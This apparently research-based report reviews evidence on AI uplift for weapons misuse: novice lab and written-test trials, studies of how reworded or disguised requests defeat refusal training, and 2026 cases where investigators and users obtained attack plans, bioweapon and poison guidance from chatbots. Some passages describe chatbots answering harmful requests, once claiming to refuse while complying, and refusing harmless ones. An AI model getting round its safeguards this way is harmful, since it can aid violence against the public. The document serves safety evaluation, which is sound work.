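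Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, and their overall accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without it. The paper's headline figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. This means the odds of a right answer, or the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, were 4.16 times as high with AI. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high.

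Novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it on a test of virology troubleshooting. Experts with internet access but no AI averaged 0.222. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests the novices asked poor questions or rejected correct answers.

The exception was a long virology task, where the AI group scored 0.534 and the comparison group 0.582. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find.

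The fourfold figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The results for six of the eight problem sets come from the same ten people. Participants also knew whether they had AI, some had previously tested language models, and a few found some of the questions online. Still, the gain was large and appeared across quite different problems, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

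The choice of comparison matters just as much for companies.

### Novices in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are rarer because they take longer and need trained staff to keep people safe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All ten attempted the same three-day exercise, chosen for its safety.

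On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed success for three of the four with ChatGPT and two of the three without it. An expert had helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

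The pilot was too small to measure uplift, but it showed how AI can fail in laboratory work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version used in the trial seemed to avoid this, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such observations are more useful than searching for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary so much.

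The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on harmless versions of the tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

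The main measure, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier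 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That is fair, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

The tasks were also much harder than expected. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against an effect as large as the researchers assumed, but weak evidence against a modest one.

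Most outside specialists had also expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

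The survey also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. They put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to raise the overall risk by much less than fivefold.

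### Why AI helps more on paper than at the bench

The figures from these trials are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic's 2.53 compares performance on plans, Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 is an odds ratio for test answers, and Hong and colleagues' 1.42 compares success rates on physical tasks. The 2026 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label doesn't specify the design, what the researchers are estimating, or the direction of the effect.

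The gap between written and laboratory results is probably real. Part of it comes from tacit knowledge, which people pick up more easily by watching than by reading. Both groups in the Cambridge trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Written tests also spare novices some of the work they would have to do in a lab, because experts write the questions, using the right terms and including the details that matter. In a lab, novices have to notice that something has gone wrong and work out what to ask. They also may not recognise a bad answer, and acting on one can waste days, whereas on a test they lose only a mark. In the Cambridge trial, the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

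Laboratory work is also done in stages, so one difficult stage can make progress at another hard to detect. If AI raised success at one stage from 55% to 69%, roughly as it did for growing cells, but only 10% of people got through the next stage with or without it, overall success would rise from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial with 150 people would almost certainly miss that difference.

Tacit knowledge explains only part of the results. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells difficult because it is a hands-on skill, but both groups did well at it, and AI helped most clearly with this task. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, partly because they suggested wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct these errors of knowledge and reasoning without anyone becoming more skilled with their hands.

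Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, working alone, scored 0.58 on what appears to be the same virology test on which novices using mid-2025 models scored 0.277. The Cambridge result is therefore poor evidence of how much the best models of late 2026 could help a novice. It is better evidence that a high test score can overstate how much a model helps novices, because the best models of 2025 already beat experts on such tests.

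Access to a better model may not be enough if people don't know how to use it. In the Cambridge trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so it is unclear how much participants would have gained from better training.

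### What carries over to chemistry

None of the laboratory trials that Gupta and colleagues compared involved chemical weapons. The evidence for chemistry comes from written plans, tests and expert opinion.

The gap between getting a good answer and completing the work should exist in chemistry too, because chemistry involves many steps and a novice may not recognise a mistake. The gap could be smaller than in biology if Danzig is right that trained people can follow a chemical recipe. In that case, written help would be more useful in chemistry, and the weak laboratory results from biology may understate the risk there.

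By contrast, the Amazon trial found no technical uplift for chemical plans. A search engine may already provide most of what a novice can use from a model.

A laboratory trial in chemistry would help to settle this, but it would be hard to design safely. Biologists can use a harmless virus to test many of the skills needed to work with a dangerous one. A harmless chemical could test whether novices can follow a procedure, but it would not reproduce the danger to the person making the weapon.

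### What trials can and can't settle

Trials need more participants when success is rare. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. It would need about 600 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, and more than 600,000 to detect a rise from 0.001% to 0.003%, which no laboratory could accommodate. Researchers therefore have to study easier tasks, or parts of the work, and infer how much AI would help with the whole task.

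Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A determined plotter might work for months, while participants in the Amazon trial had six hours to write a plan. But a plotter would also have to find materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police, whereas the Cambridge trial provided the materials and the laboratory. One of that trial's senior authors acknowledges in a post on METR's website that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect, and stresses that the trial tested only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work (METR, 2026).

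People with more training could benefit from AI more than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts may use AI to fill gaps in a neighbouring field. Gupta and colleagues excluded such people, partly because their existing skills could be mistaken for uplift from AI. A control group with the same training would solve that problem, but it would still be difficult in practice to recruit enough experts and to decide what counts as success on work that nobody has done before.

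Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Either would make uplift look smaller. In the Cambridge trial, the researchers blocked AI tools during sessions, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI to study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. As AI becomes part of ordinary search, a comparison group without it also becomes less representative of real people.

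Trials are also slow and expensive. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers launched four new frontier models. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether cheaper written tests predict what people can do. A company could release a model in the meantime and strengthen its safeguards if a trial found a problem. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the company can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

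## Whether a refusal survives a change of wording

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's answers. Refusal training is meant to stop a public chatbot from giving those answers to someone who asks for help with a weapon. Developers and researchers usually test this training by wording each harmful request only one way. If the model refuses that wording but answers another with the same aim, the test makes the model look safer than it is.

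### One request in five wordings

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how often rewording a request changes whether a model refuses it. They gave five models 370 harmful requests from two public test sets, each in its original form and four rewordings. Every model received the same texts, so differences between models can't come from differences in the rewordings.

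A sixth model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it contained usable harmful content. An answer can be safe without being a refusal, for example if it is too general to help. GPT-4o refused 90.8% of the original requests and answered 5.4% unsafely, so about 4% of its answers were neither refusals nor unsafe.

The requests covered physical harm, cybercrime, fraud and violent crime, and were not specific to CBRN weapons. All five models are older than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The study is therefore better evidence of how refusal training works in general than of how current chatbots respond to weapons questions.

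No rewording made unsafe answers more common across all the models. Testing four rewordings on five models gave 20 comparisons with the original requests. Only six differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and in five of those the rewording made unsafe answers less common. The tests could have missed modest effects because they use only the requests whose result changed, typically about 26 per comparison.

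The results look different when they are combined request by request. The table gives percentages of the 370 harmful requests, except in the last column, which comes from a separate set of 250 harmless ones.

| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Unsafe in the worst single wording | Unsafe in at least one of the five | Safe in the original, unsafe in a rewording | Harmless requests refused only when reworded |
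|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how both findings can be true. Each of the four rewordings lowered the model's unsafe-answer rate, but the requests it answered unsafely differed from one wording to another. It answered 55 requests unsafely in their original form and another 48 only after rewording, for a total of 103. Comparing only the average rates would miss those 48 and suggest that rewording made the model safer.

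Zhou and colleagues report that 5 to 13% of all 370 requests were newly unsafe. That is about 6% to 15% of the requests that had passed the original test. A developer who relied on the original wordings would have counted all of these newly unsafe requests as handled safely.

Rewording also made the models refuse harmless requests they had answered before, at roughly similar rates. This was the more common change for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The harmless requests covered different subjects from the harmful ones, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

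In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) found the same inconsistency in a larger collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts, divided into groups of different wordings of the same request. Models refused some wordings while accepting close paraphrases. The share of prompts refused ranged from about 2% to over 60%, depending on the model.

Refusals therefore seem erratic, with models answering some unsafe requests and refusing some legitimate ones. If developers trained a model to refuse more often, it would probably give fewer unsafe answers but also turn away more students and researchers.

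### How much the failures overlap

GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5.4%, 7.0%, 6.2%, 4.3% and 6.2% of the requests in the five wordings. If the results were independent, like separate coin tosses, the chance of a safe answer in all five wordings would be 0.946 × 0.930 × 0.938 × 0.957 × 0.938, or about 0.74, and the model would have answered about 26% of the requests unsafely at least once. The observed figure was 12.4%, less than half of that.

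The five rates correspond to 108 unsafe answers, which fell on 46 requests. If GPT-4o had answered each of these requests unsafely in only one wording, there would have been 108 of them, or 29% of the set. If the unsafe answers had overlapped as much as possible, they would have fallen on 26 requests, or 7%. The actual number is between these extremes, so GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to some requests in several wordings and to others in only one.

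The original wordings exposed 20 of the 46 requests. Averaged over the five models, a single wording exposed 53% of the requests that any of the five wordings exposed, and three wordings exposed 85%. Developers can't use these figures to determine how many wordings are enough, because the figures leave out every wording the researchers didn't try. Three of the four rewordings were also closely related, which probably increased the overlap in the requests they exposed.

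Zhou and colleagues checked whether repetition alone could explain the result, since five attempts give a model five chances to fail. They sent each original request, unchanged, to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times. Repetition did not turn a safe answer into an unsafe one for any of the 370 requests. DeepSeek-V3 phrased 98% of its repeated answers differently, but the judge's verdict on them never changed.

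That test isolates the effect of wording, but it doesn't show that repeating a request is useless in practice, because the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero and chatbots usually run with some. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a much larger test, which collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 unchanged requests. The number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose between 6-fold and 60-fold.

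The judge's mistakes could also explain the result. If it randomly marked 1% of safe answers as unsafe, almost 4% of requests would appear newly unsafe after four rewordings, not far below the 5.4% found for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stable verdicts in the repeat test make random errors of that size unlikely, but the judge could still consistently misread answers to one kind of wording.

To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 answers without seeing its verdicts. Agreement on unsafe answers was 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also had a second AI judge rescore 250 answers. It agreed with the first on 238 of them, but most of those answers were plainly safe. One judge marked 21 answers unsafe and the other marked 19, and only 14 answers were marked unsafe by both, out of 26 marked by at least one. The overall rates are probably about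 right, but the verdict on any single borderline answer is much less certain.

### Two studies with much larger effects

Two studies from Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, found that rewording made far more difference. In Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), it raised the average unsafe-answer rate across 25 models from 8% to 43%. In Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), the rate rose from 4% to 55% across 31 models, and was 57% for CBRN requests.

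The rates behind these averages vary widely between providers. In the first study, the rate for reworded requests was 5% for Anthropic's models, 9% for OpenAI's, and 72% for the worst provider's. In the second, it was 17% for Anthropic's, about 42% for OpenAI's, and above 65% for several other providers'. Each model counts equally in the averages, regardless of how many people use it, so adding a few models with weak safeguards would raise them without any chatbot becoming less safe.

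The gaps are even wider for CBRN requests. In the second study, two Anthropic models gave no unsafe answers to them, while some other companies' models answered more than 80% unsafely. Judging by the percentages, most models received about 45 such requests. A model that failed 5% of the time would still answer all 45 safely about one time in ten, so zero unsafe answers is encouraging but doesn't show that a model never fails.

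Both studies sent single requests to the models through the developers' standard interfaces. Bisconti and colleagues used the default safety settings and acknowledge that they did not test additional filters or other protections a finished product may have. Their results therefore apply more to models with a single-layer filter than to products with several checks.

### What an unsafe-answer rate measures

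The measured success rate of attempts to get past refusals depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested three small, older models and scored the results in several ways. For one method, an automated check that looked only for common refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96%, while a language model that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

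More capable judges make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that the judges often did little better than chance. An automated judge had flagged all of the answers, but by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. The test was unusually hard because this selection left out the many plain refusals that a judge would easily get right. The result is a reason for caution about borderline answers, and doesn't mean that four-fifths of all reported failures are false.

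Both Icaro Lab studies used panels of three AI judges and took the majority verdict. A panel helps if its members make different mistakes, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Weapons chemistry could be similarly difficult to judge, because it takes expertise to tell a useful answer from a vague one.

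The judges in the second Icaro Lab study had to mark an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain. According to the published instructions, they also saw only the answer, not the request that prompted it, so they could spot dangerous-looking content but couldn't tell whether the answer did what the user wanted.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that their labelling was conservative, so the true rates are probably higher. They had five people label 600 answers and report that these labels agreed strongly with the panel's. But they counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, which could include answers that try to help but contain nothing useful.

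It is possible to estimate how much such errors matter. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected rate as the sum of two parts: the unsafe answers that the judge catches and the safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true unsafe share is *a*, the judge catches a share *t* of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones, then:

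measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and flags 55% of all answers as unsafe. The true unsafe rate is about 59% if the judge wrongly flags 4% of safe answers, about 42% if it wrongly flags 30%, and only 12.5% if it wrongly flags half.

In the second Icaro Lab study, the judges flagged just 4% of answers to the original requests, so they can't have wrongly flagged many ordinary refusals. Error could explain most of the increase on the reworded requests only if the judges made far more mistakes there. That is possible, since answers to reworded requests may look quite different, but the increase is large enough that some of it is almost certainly real.

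The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one method 392 attempts at each request and another method only one. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method was more effective.

Researchers also have to choose requests that a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly prohibited requests about politics from another study and judged that only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving correctly. The Icaro Lab averages similarly combine weapons requests with requests for advice on elections, law and health, so the separate CBRN figure is more relevant here.

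None of these rates measures whether the answers were correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this safely. They trained or instructed models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, got past the refusals with existing methods, and checked the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92% compared with the same model before it was made to refuse, though some methods caused little loss.

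An unsafe answer may therefore be much worse than the model's best work, but a developer can't count on that. The Icaro Lab studies did not test whether the models' CBRN answers would work, so the 57% figure doesn't measure uplift.

### Why the effects differ so much

Icaro Lab and Zhou's team both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models can't explain the gap between their results. In the first Icaro Lab study, rewording raised the model's unsafe-answer rate from 10% to 67%. In Zhou's study, no rewording raised the rate, and the total for all five wordings was only 28%. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash differed similarly between the two studies.

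The results most likely differ because the rewordings had different purposes. Zhou used neutral variations that left the aim of the request visible, while Icaro Lab designed its rewordings to make the aim harder to recognise. Zhou's test estimates how much a model's behaviour varies when people happen to phrase things differently, and Icaro Lab's estimates how well the model resists someone trying to get around it. A low rate in the first kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

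Differences in measurement probably also explain part of the gap. Zhou's judge saw the original request and looked for content that someone could use, a stricter standard than engagement with the request, and this difference could have inflated Icaro Lab's rates. Zhou's study also cut off answers at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which could have lowered its rates because a longer answer might have become harmful later.

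The researchers also checked their rewordings differently. Zhou's judge found that between 82% and 94% kept the aim of the original request, depending on the type of rewording. Leaving out those that didn't hardly changed the results, with the total for Gemini 2.5 Pro falling from 27.8% to 25.9%. Bisconti and colleagues checked only that each reworded request still belonged to the same category of harm. This is a looser test, because a request can stay in the category of weapons while becoming so general that answering it does little damage.

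Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes by giving the same models both sets of rewordings and having the same judge score the answers, with people checking a sample. Existing results from both lines of research indicate that a refusal in one wording is weak evidence of a refusal in another, but they differ on how weak that evidence is.

### Why refusal training generalises poorly

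Researchers proposed the two best-known explanations soon after ChatGPT appeared. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called them mismatched generalisation and competing objectives.

Mismatched generalisation means that a model's knowledge extends further than its safety training. A model learns language and science from a much wider range of text than the examples that teach it to refuse. It may therefore understand a harmful request worded in a way those examples never covered. Because it has also learned to answer requests by default, it can then answer this one instead of refusing.

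Some evidence suggests that models learn to refuse particular cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that the harmless requests models wrongly refuse tend to resemble cues from their safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal phrase from the explanation of why a request is harmful, to investigate whether the training answers contribute to the problem. A model that sees the same stock phrase after many similar requests could learn to connect the phrase with the requests' vocabulary instead of their purpose.

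This would explain why rewording causes errors in both directions. The chatbot refuses a harmless question that contains familiar warning signs and answers a harmful one that lacks them. The link between familiar cues and needless refusals is reasonably well supported. It is still a conjecture that the same mechanism explains the unsafe answers of today's leading chatbots, partly because their developers don't publish the safety training data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a successful rewording was unlike the training examples, and it would be circular to infer this from its success.

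Bisconti and colleagues found that within some companies' model families, the smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers to reworded requests than the larger ones. This fits the idea that a model's knowledge can extend beyond what its safety training covers. The researchers hypothesize that small models may not understand what an unusual request is asking for, and so can't give a harmful answer. Anthropic's larger models also had low rates of unsafe answers in that study, so a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to get around.

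Developers train a model both to follow the user's instructions and to decline harmful requests, and these competing objectives sometimes conflict. The model can comply with a harmful request when the wording gives it a strong reason to help and only a weak sign of danger.

The conflict between safety and helpfulness is well established, and companies measure it when they report needless refusals alongside unsafe answers. It is less clear how often this conflict causes a particular failure. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained AI agents for safety, for helpfulness, or for both, in different orders. The agents never learned strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the training data contained some. But the effects of safety training persisted through later training for helpfulness. The experiment studied agents carrying out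 tasks, and they may not behave like a chatbot answering a question about weapons.

More recent research has examined how models represent requests internally. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, according to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a 2026 paper on testing refusals. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in two small open-weight models and the same pattern across five model families. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC* proposes that some successful attacks suppress the refusal without removing the representation of harm.

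Experiments found the separation in the models studied. It is unknown whether it explains failures in the largest commercial models, because outside researchers can't examine those models' internal activity. Icaro Lab had not identified the cause of its own results either, according to Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the first study (DW, 2025).

The right fix depends on why the model answers a reworded request. If it fails to detect that the request is harmful, it probably needs more varied safety training. If it detects the harm and answers anyway, the developer has to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish between these two faults.

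## What deployed chatbots gave investigators and users in 2026

Most studies of rewording test a model without the classifiers and account monitoring used in public products. In 2026, a US government agency and two newspapers examined what those products gave people. Their findings are easy to misread because "a chatbot helped plan an attack" can mean that it answered a request, that the answer was correct, or that the answer let someone do something they otherwise couldn't. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to establish the others.

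### The covert test of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the study. Investigators ran the test in spring 2026, and GAO reports that each chatbot produced a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours.

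None of the plans involved CBRN weapons. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled the four chatbots A to D in the results. GAO has not disclosed which chatbot produced which plan.

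The safeguards reacted in every case. GAO lists refusals, removal of information and account suspensions among the responses. The chatbots therefore detected at least some of the requests as harmful, but the investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques and finished their plans.

GAO checked whether the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Most studies of unsafe answers are less thorough because their judges only read the text. GAO's conclusion is still an opinion, like the estimates of success in the Amazon trial, because nobody carried out the plans.

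Investigators tested each chatbot only once, so the results can't show whose safeguards are weakest and give only a rough idea of how often such attempts succeed. If the four chatbots are equally hard to get around, the true chance of success could be anywhere from about half to near certainty, because four attempts with a 47% chance each would still all succeed about 5% of the time. Each attempt took hours of work by investigators who carried on after a refusal, so someone who types a single request would have a much lower chance.

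GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but believes the chatbots made a difference by combining it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That would be a form of uplift, though the test had no comparison group to measure it against.

The result applies only partly to CBRN weapons. Developers train models to refuse in much the same way for every kind of weapon, so models that fail to refuse requests about explosives may also fail on chemical weapons. But companies have built their strongest checks outside the model for biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts it had banned, describes its classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development as a recent addition. Someone asking Claude about a bomb in the spring therefore probably faced fewer checks than someone asking about a dangerous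 virus.

Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the agency had concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk to the country. Hassan warned that the same information "could be deadly in the hands of a terrorist". All four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of security and have improved their safeguards since the spring. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked for them so they could work on the specific failures. Repeating the test would show whether the improvements were enough.

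### The scientists' transcripts

In April 2026, The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed obtaining genetic material, turning it into biological weapons and using them in public places. The conversations came from scientists, some of whom had worked for AI companies testing products for catastrophic risks. The Star reprinted the article as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

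In summer 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot before its launch. It gave him a plan for modifying a dangerous pathogen and releasing it. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper. The company later added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so outsiders can't check whether the launched version gives similar answers.

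His remark partly answers the objection that experts wrote the questions in the transcripts. Knowing the right question matters less when a chatbot offers the next step unprompted, although a novice would still have trouble spotting its mistakes.

The Times asked seven specialists in virology and biosecurity to review the transcripts. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the proposed ways to spread infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because they often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could not take apart and put back together. He too was more concerned about experienced people.

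Kuhn and Palacios worry most about people with far more training than the companies' lower thresholds assume. If they are right, a safeguard designed mainly to keep well-known recipes from novices would miss much of the danger. A better safeguard would also be harder to build, because a skilled biologist's harmful questions look much like other biologists' questions.

Some of the answers contained errors. A scientist in the Midwest asked Google's Deep Research how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic and received about 8,000 words of instructions. He judged that they were not entirely accurate but would still significantly help someone with bad intentions. How much they would help depends on whether the reader could find and correct the errors.

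In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help assembling a deadly pathogen and got accurate instructions. He put the unassembled parts in test tubes, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. This showed that an expert could obtain the parts, but it did not test whether a novice could, or whether anyone could have assembled them with only a chatbot's guidance.

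Another of Esvelt's conversations shows how hard it can be to count refusals. ChatGPT wrote that it would not help with one kind of modelling because the results would be too easy to misuse, then produced a model of that kind. An automated check that looked only for refusal phrases would have marked the conversation as safe. OpenAI said the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, which could be true even though the refusal failed.

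Google and Anthropic also said that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. Google's biologists concluded that Esvelt's conversations with Gemini contained only public, harmless information. Google said its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one for the pandemic virus. But The Times cited a new report in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology prompts.

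Updating a chatbot may not help much if the older version remains available. When the Times asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, a newer model refused and suggested an older one, which then answered in some detail. Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. This is a sensible way to limit needless refusals if Anthropic has judged the older model's abilities correctly, but it is odd in this case because Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters specifically to block discussion of that threat.

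The scientists and the companies are largely making different claims, and both could be right. The scientists are alarmed that the chatbots answered and that specialists found some answers realistic, while the companies reply that the answers would not have enabled an attack. Neither side can publish the full transcripts to prove its case, and neither is neutral. The scientists chose which conversations to share, the companies' reviewers assessed their employers' products, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. An outside body such as CAISI could resolve more of the dispute by having specialists read complete conversations, including those that ended in a refusal.

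### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons

The people in the Times article were testing the chatbots, but on 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that members of the public had asked for similar things. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, OpenAI or others had noticed hundreds of people around the world asking ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. Pearl cautions that the Journal strongly implies, but doesn't fully establish, that these were real users and not testers.

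Some people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and bioweapons got step-by-step instructions. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's sources. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees thought even high school biology students could follow some of the guides.

People with relevant expertise assessed the content, which is stronger evidence that the answers were right than an unsafe-answer rate. Their verdict doesn't show that the users could have completed the work, which few novices managed in the Cambridge laboratory trial. That trial is less reassuring about poisons, because making them may take fewer steps than making a virus.

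OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, so the figure of "hundreds" is a poor guide to the risk of mass harm, since many poisoners target a single person. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) describes a user who got detailed instructions for making ricin and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. Such a murder would fall far below the 100 casualties that Gupta and colleagues set as their minimum, so counting only large attacks would leave out a danger that chatbots may already pose.

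OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It said it refers such conversations to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. A ban stops the chatbot from giving more help, but the user still has any instructions they have already read. Bans therefore protect better against a long project, in which the user keeps returning with new problems, than against a short one that needs a single good answer.

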